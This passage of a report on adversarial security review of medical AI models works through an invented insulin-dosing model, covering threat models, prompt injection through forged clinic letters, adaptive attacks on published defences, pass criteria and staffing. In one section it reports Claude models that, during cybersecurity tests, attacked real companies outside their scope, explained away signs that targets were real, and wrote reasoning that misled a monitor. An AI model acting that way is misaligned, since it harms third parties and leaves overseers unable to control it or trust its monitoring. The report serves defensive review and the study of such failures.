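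A review also doesn't have to be exhaustive. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) draws on an earlier proposal for responsible AI in healthcare, which holds that a model should undergo some adversarial evaluation before use but need not withstand the most powerful known attack. The paper proposes a test that AI agents could run automatically. If the test works reliably, a first check could become cheap enough for small companies.

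The objection therefore supports giving some models a shorter review, but not skipping the review of a model that could injure people. A company with a fixed budget should still correct a known dosing error before it pays anyone to look for an unlikely attack.

### Which lessons transfer

How well the record of implantable device hacking applies to AI depends on the kind of model. The table compares software that only scores scans with a language model that reads both images and text.

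| Lesson from devices | Software that scores scans | Language model that reads images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Good results in ordinary use don't show that a system can resist attack | Transfers | Transfers |
| The system should check who sent its input | Transfers | Transfers in part, because a trusted sender can pass on a hostile instruction |
| Testers should check what a system must refuse as well as what it must do | Transfers to the software around the model, but less well to the diagnosis | Transfers in part, because developers can forbid some behaviour but can't list every harmful request |
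| An attacker usually has to be near the patient | Does not transfer if the scans travel over a network | Does not transfer |
| Repairs take months and may require surgery | Does not transfer to hosted software; installed copies may still be slow to update | Does not transfer to hosted models; old copies of released weights may never be repaired |
| Reviewers need to consider only outside threats and accidental faults | Transfers | Does not transfer if the model can act through other software |

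The lesson about ordinary use transfers best because it concerns how people test a product rather than how it works. Cardiologists and radiologists both test products on cases that nobody has tampered with. The lessons about distance and repair depend on radios, batteries and surgery, so AI developers should not copy them.

Much of FDA's security advice for devices is a sensible starting point for a model that scores scans, with added tests for altered images and poisoned training data. A developer of a language model that gives medical advice or controls equipment can copy less from the device record. The model's reviewers have to decide which documents, users and connected programs could give it a hostile instruction, and what the model could do if it followed one.

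## Choosing what to review, which attackers to assume and what to test

A developer planning an adversarial review has to first decide which models need one, then write a threat model, choose the tests and finally define what counts as a pass. The invented model below illustrates these decisions.

A group of eight hospitals has built a language model that recommends insulin doses for patients on its wards. The group's diabetes doctors chose the training records and checked the answers, and in trials the model was rarely wrong by more than a unit or two. The model reads each patient's glucose readings, weight, prescriptions and notes, including letters from outside clinics. It makes about 2,000 recommendations a day, and a nurse accepts or changes each one on screen. The group runs the model on its own servers and retrains it every three months. Nobody on the project has experience attacking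 systems.

### Deciding which models need a review

The choice of what to review depends on how bad the harm could be, how easily an attacker could reach the model, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

Developers should judge severity by the worst output an attacker could choose, because an attacker has no reason to limit themselves to the model's usual errors. For the dosing model, that output might be ten times the right dose, which could kill the patient.

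Exposure depends on who can give the model input or get into the computers around it. According to FDA, even a thermometer needs more protection if its readings help control a machine that a patient's safety depends on. FDA also separates the risk of attack from its general rating of software risk. Less critical software may be easier to attack than software that could do great harm. The dosing model is quite exposed because anyone who can get a letter into a patient's file can add text that the model will read.

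Reversibility covers both whether harm to the patient can be undone and whether the model can be shut off. Doctors can treat an insulin overdose with sugar if somebody notices in time, but they can't take back a dose of radiation. The hospital group can switch off its own server within minutes, but a developer who has released a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies.

I would not combine severity, exposure and reversibility into a single score, because a low guess for exposure could then cancel out a fatal outcome. Device designers were often wrong about exposure. Halperin's team, for example, communicated with a defibrillator without using its wand. I would use severity to decide whether to hold a review, and exposure and reversibility to decide how long it lasts. A model that could kill would then get at least a few days of review even if its developers believed no attacker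 could reach it.

A review also goes out of date. The developer should repeat at least part of it after any of these events:

- The developer retrains the model or replaces the model underneath it.
- The model starts to receive a new kind of input, or input from a new supplier.
- The model gains the power to do something it could previously only recommend.
- A hospital or customer starts to use it in a less protected setting.
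- Somebody publishes an attack on a similar model.

Four full reviews a year would be hard to justify for the dosing model. After each retraining, the group could instead repeat the attacks that came closest to working last time and spend a day or two looking for new ones. If the group later let the model command insulin pumps directly, the model would need a full review, because no nurse would see the dose first.

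### Writing the threat model

A threat model should name particular attackers. "Hackers" is too vague to test against, because a tester can't tell what access to start with. The hospital group might begin with these four:

| Attacker | What they want | What they can reach | What stops them now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang | A ransom | The hospital network, using a stolen password | Network monitoring, which varies between the eight hospitals |
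| An employee with a grudge | To get a colleague blamed for an injury | Patient notes and the dosing screen | Login records, if somebody reads them |
| Somebody who wants to hurt one patient | A fatal dose | A forged letter from an outside clinic | A nurse who notices that the dose looks odd |
| An intruder at the company that supplies the glucose meters | Control over many patients at once | The readings that the model receives | A check on which meter sent the reading, which a hacked meter would pass |

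The employee belongs on the list because Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. They also note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. Most attackers are more likely to start with a forged letter than with a mathematical study of the model's internals, and a review that covers only mathematical attacks would miss the forged letter.

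When a device's setting varies, FDA advises manufacturers to plan for the least secure network they expect it to be used on. For the hospital group, that means the hospital with the oldest equipment. A threat model that described only the newest hospital, where the development team works, would be misleading.

Majumdar and colleagues also want developers to state what a system must never do, as well as what it should do. Some of these rules are easy to write, such as that the dosing model must never recommend more insulin than the patient's safe limit. Others need a doctor's judgement. A rule that the model must ignore any dose mentioned in a letter would block some attacks, but a clinic's letter may correctly record how much insulin the patient takes at home. The doctors have to decide how much a letter may change the recommended dose before a nurse checks with the clinic.

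Once the group has a draft, it can look for gaps using the eight control areas from GAO's review of FDA. These are questions for the reviewers to ask about the dosing model:

| Control area | Questions about accidents | Questions about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Software testing, verification and validation | What dose does the model recommend if a glucose reading is missing, old or in the wrong unit? | Does the system refuse readings from an unregistered meter? Can an instruction hidden in a letter change the dose? |
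| Risk assessment | How often do staff mistype a patient's weight, and how much harm could that do? | Who would gain from a wrong dose? How easily could they cause one, and for how many patients at once? |
| Risk management | Does the upper limit on doses still allow enough insulin for patients who need a lot? | Could somebody raise the limit, or trigger the safety shutdown on purpose? |
| Access control | Can a nurse accept a dose for the wrong patient by mistake? | What could somebody do with a stolen password or an unlocked screen? |
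| Vulnerability and patch management | Does an update make any previously correct doses wrong? | Who watches for newly discovered flaws in the software around the model? Could an attacker send a false update? |
| Technical audit and accountability | Do the records show what the model read before each recommendation? | Could an insider change those records without anyone noticing? |
| Security-incident response | Who checks the recommendation when a patient's blood sugar collapses? | What would make that person suspect tampering, and how would they preserve the evidence? |
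| Contingency planning | Can nurses and doctors work out doses by hand if the server fails? | Could they do it in all eight hospitals for a week, with the patient records also unavailable? |

The question about unregistered meters covers what the system must refuse, which is the half of the requirement that St. Jude's testers left out.

### How device security experts look for threats

Threat modelling manuals often tell people to work through a diagram of the system one part at a time. To find out what specialists do in practice, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who work on security for medical device makers for *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*. Each specialist thought aloud while listing threats and remedies for two of three mock devices. The devices were an insulin pump connected to a glucose sensor, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer.

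The specialists mostly ignored the orderly method. They went through the parts in sequence in only six of the 24 exercises, and through pairs of connected parts in one. In another six they followed a workflow, such as the path from a surgeon's hand movement to the robot's instrument. In the remaining 11 they switched between methods or had no clear structure. Some suggested a remedy before naming any threat. One looked at the insulin pump and immediately proposed a hardware limit on the dose.

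Following a workflow is a good way to find problems that involve several parts of a system, and the hospital group could easily do this. The reviewers would follow one dose from the blood sample through the meter, the network, the patient's record, the model and the nurse's screen to the injection, asking at each point what an attacker could change. They should also follow less obvious workflows, such as retraining the model or moving a patient to another hospital.

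The flexible approach also left gaps. None of the specialists rechecked their threat model for omissions. Only two mentioned that an attacker might harm many patients at once, although the FDA asks manufacturers to consider this.

They were also unsure how to bring safety into the work. Eleven of the 12 discussed harm to patients, and six wanted companies to combine their safety and security processes, but they knew of no suitable way to use a threat model in the company's formal safety work. The most experienced had to consider safety and security in turn, saying "[I] cannot hold both concepts in my mind at the same time." Another pointed out that a completely insecure device can be safe if it never touches a patient and somebody checks every decision it makes. The dosing model partly fits that description, but only if nurses actually check the doses.

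Thompson and colleagues did not test whether flexible work finds more threats than a formal method. Their sample had only 12 people, five of whom came through the lead author's business contacts, and each exercise lasted about half an hour. The earlier research they cite doesn't settle the question either. In one classroom study of 14 student teams, more thorough design and threat modelling led to code with fewer vulnerabilities. In another study, people who used the same method still produced very different threat models.

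The interviews suggest that it is best to let reviewers explore first and give them a checklist afterwards. Reviewers who start with a checklist may stop thinking when they reach the end of it, but without one they may forget to consider an attack on many patients, as ten of these specialists apparently did.

One specialist complained that formal threat modelling kept them out of "rabbit holes" they wanted to explore. If a developer lists the permitted attacks in advance, the review will cover only attacks the developer had already thought of. The review charter, the document that sets out the reviewers' scope, access, independence and powers, should name the harmful outcomes reviewers must try to cause and the systems they must not touch, but let them choose their methods. It could also reserve perhaps a fifth of their time for unplanned leads.

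Developers can do some of this thinking before any reviewer arrives. *Security Mindset*, an essay by a security tester with more than 20 years' experience (not Schneier's essay of almost the same name), describes a rule that software teams had to imagine at least three ways to misuse every new feature. If the hospital group let nurses enter a temporary dose limit, the team might ask what would happen if somebody entered a huge number, used a colleague's account, or set the limit to zero for a whole ward.

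The same essay warns against relying on lists of known attacks. The tester reported the same flaw to one organisation year after year, because its staff kept blocking the latest example without repairing the underlying weakness. The tester still thinks such lists are worth keeping, because people may need to see many examples before they recognise the proper repair.

### What random tests can't show

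Suppose the hospital group runs its model on 3,000 patient records picked at random and finds no dangerous dose. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3000. This is about 5% for a failure rate of 0.1%, and smaller for any higher rate. The group can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 0.1% of records like these.

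Even counting only accidents, a rate just below 0.1% would mean almost two dangerous doses a day at 2,000 recommendations a day. The group would need about three million clean trials to bring the limit on that rate down to one in a million.

The calculation is hardly relevant to attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick records at random. Suppose a strange phrase makes the model multiply the dose by ten, and the phrase turns up by chance in one record in a billion. A random sample of 3,000 records has about a three in a million chance of including it. A sample of three million would raise the chance to only 0.3%. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in a letter and cause the failure every time.

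Testing the model against a fixed collection of known attacks is better, but it can also give false comfort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the 2025 study, attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases. The paper criticises the common practice of reusing published attack prompts that worked against earlier models.

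*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. The researchers tried fixed attacks on a small language model with various defences, then used attacks that changed in response to the results. The average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On a second small model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. To save money, they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But both papers support giving testers time to study the defence and try again.

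Testers also need to repeat each attack, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, warn that the result of a single run is often arbitrary for this reason. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it once will usually miss it, and needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker who can send many letters, or target many patients, doesn't need it to work every time.

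Somebody then has to judge the results. Lempinen and colleagues used a second language model as a grader, and it was right in 92% of cases. That is good enough for sorting results, but a grader with the same error rate would misjudge about 240 of 3,000 answers. Staff should read a sample of the answers it marks as safe, as well as those it marks as dangerous. The hospital group has an easier task, since ordinary software can compare each recommended dose with the patient's limit.

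### Defining a pass

The developer should write down what counts as a pass before testing starts. Otherwise, a team with a release date to meet will be tempted to decide that whatever the testers found was not serious. For the dosing model, the group might set these conditions:

- Over ten working days, testers with the access of each attacker in the threat model fail to get a dose above the patient's safe limit onto a nurse's screen.
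- They also fail to stop recommendations on more than one ward for longer than an hour.
- They try every promising attack at least 30 times.
- They first show that their attack tools work on a copy of the model without its protections.

Diabetes doctors would have to set the safe limit separately for each patient, because a dose that one patient needs could kill another. The number of days is a matter of judgement and would be higher for a more exposed model.

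The last condition is there because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. For example, *RAISED* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection, and its developers tried attacking it with a tool that improves its attacks by trial and error. In most configurations the tool never earned any reward, so it had no feedback on which attempts were better. The developers left the runs out of their results and wrote that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

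If passing the review required the model to resist every attack, probably no language model would be allowed on the wards, so the group should judge the whole system. If a hidden instruction makes the model recommend 80 units, but ordinary software outside the model blocks anything above the patient's limit of 12, the attack has failed to cause an overdose. The testers have to attack the limit as well. If the software calculates it from the patient's recorded weight, somebody who can change that record can also change the limit.

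The group should not count on nurses to catch the remaining errors unless it has also tested whether they do, by showing nurses wrong doses in a simulation and counting how many they accept.

Even a proper pass shows only that particular people, with particular access, did not succeed in the time they had. The group should record these details with the result so that nobody later quotes it as proof that the model is secure.

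### Keeping the tests from doing harm

A test can injure somebody. Halperin's team avoided this by attacking a defibrillator on a bench, but AI tests can extend beyond the test environment in ways that a bench test can't. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revealed that some of its tests had reached real companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests meant to measure how well Claude could break into computers. Each test gave Claude a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to find. Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were connected to the internet. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows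 of its data.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search of roughly 141,000 test records had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In all four incidents, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack.

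The September report also revised Anthropic's July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. Anthropic now concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic had missed this in testing before release, partly because it had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off as intended.

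Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to follow several rules:

- Check before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
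- Make sure that the task has a solution, because a model that can't find one may look for it elsewhere.
- State which systems are in and out of scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a claim that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the test as it runs, and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

The monitoring needs testing too, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

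Isolation isn't always possible, because some tests need a live connection. In a separate test, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there. In such tests, reviewers have to rely more on monitoring and a clear scope.

The hospital group's tests would be less dramatic, but a stray result could still reach a patient. The group should attack a copy of the system that has no link to working pumps, meters or patient records. Before each round of tests, it should try to reach them from the copy to confirm that it can't. The copy should contain invented patients whose names and numbers match nobody in the real hospitals, or the group could repeat the mistake with the company's name. The test screens should be in a room where no nurse could mistake a test dose for a real one. If the group uses AI agents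 as testers, it should apply Anthropic's rules to them.

These restrictions still allow the freedom Thompson's specialists wanted, because reviewers can imagine any attack as long as they try it only on the copy.

### Signs of a poor scope

Somebody who has to judge a proposed review can often spot trouble before it begins. These are reasons to send the plan back:

- It covers the model but leaves out the meters, records, screens and people around it.
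- It lists the attacks that testers may try, but no harmful outcomes for them to aim at.
- Every attacker in it is a stranger from outside.
- It counts harm one patient at a time.
- Its only test is a fixed set of published attacks, or a random sample of ordinary cases.
- The testers will examine a different version of the model from the one that patients will get.
- Nobody has defined a pass, or the developers intend to define it after seeing the results.
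- It assumes that the test system is isolated, but gives nobody the job of checking.
- It doesn't say which changes to the model would make the result out of date.

A review with a narrow scope can still be honest. A small company that can afford only three days of testing may sensibly use them all to test with forged letters, as long as it doesn't then claim to have tested the whole system.

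## Staffing the review

Outsiders found most of the published device flaws, and several of their teams included someone who knew the disease or treatment firsthand. A developer who commissions a review can deliberately choose outside reviewers and include someone with that kind of experience.

### Who found the device flaws

Eight of the nine members of the 2008 defibrillator team were computer scientists: Tadayoshi Kohno and his student Daniel Halperin at the University of Washington, and Kevin Fu with five students at the University of Massachusetts. The ninth was William Maisel, a practising cardiologist who had chaired an FDA advisory panel. According to the Allen School's *Groundbreaking study that served as the foundation for securing implantable medical devices* (2019), the team knew of nobody who had examined an implant's computer security before.

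The two professions first had to teach each other. According to a magazine profile, Innovators Under 35's *Kevin Fu* (2009), Fu and Kohno explained to Maisel's staff how security people think, and the staff taught them basic cardiology. The computer scientists knew how to attack the device and build prototype defences, including an alarm the patient could hear. Maisel understood what each therapy did for a patient and could reach doctors. Maisel and Kohno (2010) made the case for action in *Improving the Security and Privacy of Implantable Medical Devices*, published in a leading medical journal whose readers were unlikely to see a computer security paper.

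Some later teams had a similar mix. CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)* credits seven people with finding the 2019 flaws in Medtronic's heart devices. One worked for a security firm, five were university researchers, and the seventh was Rik Willems, a cardiologist at a university hospital in Leuven.

In other cases the researcher was also the patient. Jay Radcliffe attacked the kinds of insulin pump he used. Marie Moe had lived with a pacemaker for about four years when she started a project in 2015 to find out whether somebody could hack it (McGraw 2020, *Hacking Yourself*).

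Patients can also tell a team which defences they would accept. Schneier's *Security for Implantable Medical Devices* quotes a study in which 13 people with heart implants saw mock-ups of eight security systems and disliked some that would have worked technically. Nurses could give similar advice about the hospital group's insulin model. If a new security check took a nurse 15 seconds per dose, it would use more than eight hours of nursing time a day at 2,000 doses a day.

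The device researchers needed far more time than most developers could pay for. Fu's team spent nine months learning to intercept the defibrillator's signals, and still didn't know what the signals meant. Radcliffe told The Hill that he had studied one pump on and off for three and a half years. But they had to work out from the outside much of what the manufacturer already knew. A developer can save its reviewers most of that time by giving them the design documents and an engineer who answers questions.

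### Whether to trust outsiders or insiders

Doctors and engineers sometimes worry that outsiders will misjudge clinical practice. In August 2016 the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report alleging serious flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec was to share the profits. The report included a picture of error messages on a device programmer's screen as evidence of a successful attack.

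Device security researchers at the University of Michigan, working with a cardiologist, got the same messages from a properly working defibrillator that wasn't connected to a heart. In the university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016), Fu, by then at Michigan, said the screen might startle an "armchair engineer", but a clinician would see that nobody had plugged the device in.

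The Michigan team called the report inconclusive, not false. That was wise, because a year later CISA published real flaws that MedSec had found in St. Jude's pacemakers. MedSec was right that the company had security problems, but it had presented an ordinary warning as proof of an attack. A cardiologist could probably have caught the mistake in minutes. MedSec was independent of the manufacturer, but it stood to gain from an alarming report.

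Insiders, on the other hand, may share the builders' assumptions. St. Jude's own testers never checked whether the home monitor blocked unauthorized access. Regulators had the same difficulty. In RAPS's *Former FDA cybersecurity guru warns of ‘catastrophe’ without dedicated staff*, Fu recalled that when he gave a talk on device security at the FDA in 2006, one person found it interesting and the rest "kind of shrugged". He didn't blame the agency, because most manufacturers were unaware of the risk too.

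The published cases exaggerate the outsiders' advantage, though. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can repair it without telling anybody, so its staff's successes rarely appear in the record. Insiders also know where else to look. CISA's 2019 warning about Medtronic's insulin pumps credits six outside researchers, including Radcliffe and Barnaby Jack, and then Medtronic's own "variant analysis", a search for related forms of a known weakness. Medtronic could check its whole range this way, not just the pump Radcliffe wore.

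Both worries are justified, and a developer can deal with them by giving people different jobs. Outsiders should lead the search for attacks, and an engineer from the project should explain the system to them. A clinician who didn't help build the system should judge the harm, because a doctor who chose the training records may be reluctant to believe that the model could kill someone.

### Six ways to find reviewers

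The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Option | Cost to the developer | Knowledge of the field | Independence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the builders | A few days per person | High | None | They test what they already expect |
| A security specialist in each team | Part of one salary per team | Grows with time | Low | Deadlines crowd out the security work |
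| A central internal team | Several full salaries | Low without help from experts | Moderate | Too many products for too few people |
| Paid outside testers | High daily fees | Varies with who is hired | Moderate to high | They run out of time before they understand the system |
| An independent institute | Often no fee, but staff time | Varies | High | It has no time for this model |
| An open bounty | A payment per flaw, plus staff to check reports | Unpredictable | High | Many minor reports, little on clinical harm |

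Training the builders is worth doing because they make design decisions every week, whereas reviewers may come once a year. But *Security Mindset*, which draws on a tester's experience, reports that it was hard to instil the habit of thinking about security in most software engineers. Developing one or two security "champions" in a team worked much better. Champions still need support from their leaders. In the tester's experience, the best predictor of an organisation's number of security defects was how far its leaders backed the work, including through pay and bonuses.

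Microsoft has a central red team that had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams, which have the staff to make them. Reviewers can then move on to the next product, and nobody has to criticise their own repair. They can also apply what they learned from one product to another, which a champion inside a single team can't easily do.

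Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that simple attacks often work as well as, and sometimes better than, mathematical ones that require full access to a model. In one operation, the weakness was outdated, ordinary video software that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. A hospital group should therefore probably hire a tester who knows hospital networks before it hires a machine-learning researcher.

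Sinha and colleagues recommend combining cybersecurity and AI red-teaming skills in one team. Some specialists would rather keep AI red teams separate because they fear that cybersecurity rules will stifle a field that is still changing fast. That worry may be reasonable for a research laboratory, but it is a weak reason for a hospital to buy two separate reviews, because an attacker can use a stolen password and a forged letter in the same attack.

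OpenAI has used outside reviewers for its major releases since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The company chooses people to suit the expected risks, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). For the language model GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias. Scientists helped assess how well its o1 models could plan biology experiments.

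OpenAI's staff usually decide first which areas to test, and outside reviewers then narrow or widen the list. The staff know the model best at that stage, but their assumptions can carry over into the review. A developer could reduce that risk by asking the outside reviewers for their own list before showing them the company's.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of review takes a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may be unable to do it on a large scale. They recommend turning the reviewers' findings into tests that staff can repeat cheaply. They also note that some reviewers have research or business interests and gain an advantage from seeing a model early. Paying reviewers creates another conflict, since a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to keep the developer happy.

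Universities and government institutes avoid the second problem if the developer isn't paying them. University researchers found many of the device flaws without charging the manufacturers, but they chose which devices to test and when. The UK AI Security Institute tests some of the most capable models and is unlikely to have time for one hospital group's dosing software. A developer should welcome such a review but not count on getting one.

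A bounty programme pays strangers for the flaws they find. *Security Mindset* recommends starting with small payments, which bring in the easy discoveries, and raising them later. A very large bounty that goes unclaimed is some evidence of security. The hospital group can't let strangers attack the system used on its wards, so it would have to offer them an isolated copy. It would also need somebody to read their reports. Radcliffe, in *A boy and his insulin pump(s)*, notes that Johnson & Johnson had no formal programme for receiving vulnerability reports when he found flaws in one of its pumps in 2016.

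For a developer like the hospital group, the best combination is probably one champion in the project all year and paid outside testers for the full review. The group can add a bounty once it has repaired the obvious flaws. A company with dozens of models could also justify a central team.

### Who should rate severity

Rating most findings takes both a security specialist and a doctor. The specialist can judge how easy an attack would be and how many patients it could reach, and the doctor can judge what it would do to each patient. If a forged letter adds six units to a recommended dose, a tester who was hoping for an 80-unit overdose might call the finding minor, but a doctor would know that six extra units could make a frail patient unconscious.

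A review also needs people who can take technical measurements. *Correlation is Not Causation*, a short report on the disputed St. Jude evidence, describes how engineers measured the implant's electrical output while the error messages were on the screen and found that it was still pacing normally. The cardiologist Thomas Crawford then confirmed that this behaviour was normal. An AI review could follow the same order, with testers reproducing a wrong dose before anyone debates how bad it is.

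Two separate scores would work better than one. The security specialist would rate ease and reach, the doctor would rate harm, and neither could lower the other's score. This also suits how people think, since even Thompson's experienced specialists struggled to keep safety and security in mind at once. If the scores lead to different decisions about a repair, somebody responsible for patient safety should hear both people and then decide.

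Reviewers should write down their reasons as well. OpenAI often asks its reviewers to record a risk level with notes on how they chose it. Without such notes, a developer who disagrees six months later can't tell whether the reviewer misunderstood the model or knew something the developer had missed.

Patients may weigh the risks differently from either professional. Radcliffe said that he "would not hesitate" to put his own children on the Johnson & Johnson pump if doctors recommended one (Peters, 2016, *Researcher Roots Out Security Flaws In Insulin Pumps*). He compared giving up a pump over this risk to refusing to fly in case the aeroplane crashed. But he told patients who took the risk more seriously that they could switch off the pump's radio. His opinion is valuable because he understood both the flaw and the disease, though other patients didn't have to agree.

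The project's developers should supply facts for the ratings but should not set the ratings themselves. They know whether a safety limit would block a particular dose, but they also have a release date to meet.

### What AI agents can do as reviewers

AI can take over much of the repetitive work. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free tool that produces variations of an attack, sends them to a model and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with a major shift from fully manual testing to testing by people with automated help.

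AI agents can now carry out several stages of a real break-in. Claude Mythos 5 did this when it got into a security company's systems during one of Anthropic's tests, although nobody had intended it to. A developer that uses only human testers may therefore underestimate what an attacker with a similar agent could do.

In testing the insulin model, agents would be especially good at repetition. If the testers find 200 promising variations of a forged letter and try each one 30 times, they need 6,000 runs, which would take a person 25 eight-hour days at two minutes per run. An agent could do the runs while the testers worked on something else, and ordinary software could check every dose against the patient's limit.

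Judging the results is harder when no such limit exists. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model could judge simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but was less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, so they used human experts there. Models have improved considerably since that paper appeared in January 2025. But in 2026 the grader that Lempinen's team tested was still wrong in 8% of cases, and more than a third of the leads from Hallajiyan's automated tool were false.

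None of these figures compares an agent with a skilled person reviewing the same medical model. The hospital group could make a rough comparison by planting ten known weaknesses in its test copy and counting how many the agents and the human testers each find.

People still have to decide which harms matter, confirm that a surprising result is real and judge its effect on a patient. They also have to visit the wards, because an agent that reads only the software won't detect that nurses share a password or leave a screen unlocked. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models become more expert, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky the models' answers are. Automation may therefore reduce the days of expert work a developer has to pay for but make each expert harder to find.

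### A staffing plan for the insulin model

The figures in this plan are illustrative. It assumes the ten days of testing described earlier.

| Role | Who fills it | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead tester | A security specialist from an outside firm, with hospital experience | 15 | Plans the review, attacks the network and records, writes the report |
| Second tester | An outside specialist in attacks on language models | 12 | Attacks the model through letters and notes, supervises the AI agents |
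| Clinical judge | A diabetes doctor from a hospital outside the group | 4 | Helps to define harmful outcomes, rates the harm, checks the repairs |
| Ward adviser | A nurse who did not work on the model | 3 | Shows how staff really use the screen, comments on proposed defences |
| Technical guide | An engineer from the project | 6 | Builds the isolated copy, answers the testers' questions |
| Review owner | The group's director of patient safety | 2 | Receives the report, settles disagreements over severity |

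This adds up to 42 days. If the outside testers charge $2,000 a day and the doctor $1,500, together they cost $60,000. The group's own staff cost $6,600 at $600 a day, and running the agents costs $3,400, for a total of $70,000. The model makes about 730,000 recommendations a year, so one full review a year would cost roughly ten cents per recommendation.

The testers and the outside doctor report to the director of patient safety, who should not report to the head of the project or receive a bonus for launching on time. The engineer keeps the same manager but does no other work during those six days.

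Between full reviews, one of the project's engineers would spend half a day a week as its security champion. After each retraining, an outside tester would return for two days, and the doctor would be available for half a day to judge anything new.

A small company could start with one outside tester for three days and a doctor for half a day. It would have to choose a single attacker to imitate, and its report should name the attackers it left out.

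### How understaffing shows

The FDA's experience shows the danger of depending on one expert. In 2021 the agency appointed Fu as its first head of medical device cybersecurity, for a one-year term as an "expert-in-residence", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA names its first medical device cybersecurity director*. JD Supra reported that his duties included training and mentoring the staff who review devices. That was a good use of a temporary specialist, because the staff could retain some of his knowledge after he left.

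Fu stayed for about 18 months. Afterwards he told RAPS that the staff were expert and committed, but that they all had other duties that competed with cybersecurity. He worried about two security incidents happening at once, or one happening while key staff were on holiday. He also expected a severe shortage of device security specialists over the next 10 to 30 years, partly because few professors could train them. As a professor in the field, he had an interest in saying so, but developers who try to hire someone with both skills will probably agree.

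The agency later lost staff across its device centre. At a congressional hearing in April 2025, witnesses warned that the job cuts could weaken device security, according to MedTech Dive. A year after the cuts, MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads* described tired staff and divisions without team leaders. Lawyers and consultants who dealt with the centre noticed less consistent feedback on applications. These accounts concern device reviewers in general, and they don't show that anyone approved an insecure device because of the cuts.

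A review of an AI model can show similar signs. The testers may try each attack only once because they have no time to repeat it. The doctor may see only a written summary, or the project engineer may return to other work and leave questions unanswered for days. When the same person has to find a flaw, rate it and check the repair, one mistake can affect all three stages. The director can look for weak points before the review starts by asking who would take over if each person fell ill.

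If the hospital group can't afford all 42 days, it should test fewer attackers and keep the outside doctor. The doctor's four days cost $6,000 in this plan. Without them, the group could spend far more repairing a harmless fault while leaving a fatal one in place.

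## Giving reviewers authority

St. Jude Medical commissioned an outside security assessment of its heart devices, dated 2 April 2014. The assessors warned St. Jude about its universal unlock code, among other dangers. In a 2017 warning letter to Abbott, St. Jude's new owner, FDA found that St. Jude had not accurately included the results in its own risk ratings.

St. Jude revised its risk assessments after the outside assessors reported, issuing a new one for the home monitor seven weeks later and another in April 2015. In both, the company rated the risks that remained after its protections as acceptable, although the outside report had found several of them inadequately controlled. A manager who read only the company's documents would not have known that the assessors disagreed.

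The company made a different mistake with a second outside report, dated 25 August 2016, which was apparently the Muddy Waters report, according to Fox Business' *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators* (2017). St. Jude corrected the home monitor's software and released it to everyone on 9 January 2017. But its own procedure for corrective action required it to investigate the cause fully and confirm that the correction worked and did no damage elsewhere. The company did not approve the request to start that procedure until 7 February, four weeks after the release and the day FDA's inspection began. FDA found that the company had not confirmed that these steps were completed, but did not claim that the new software was faulty.

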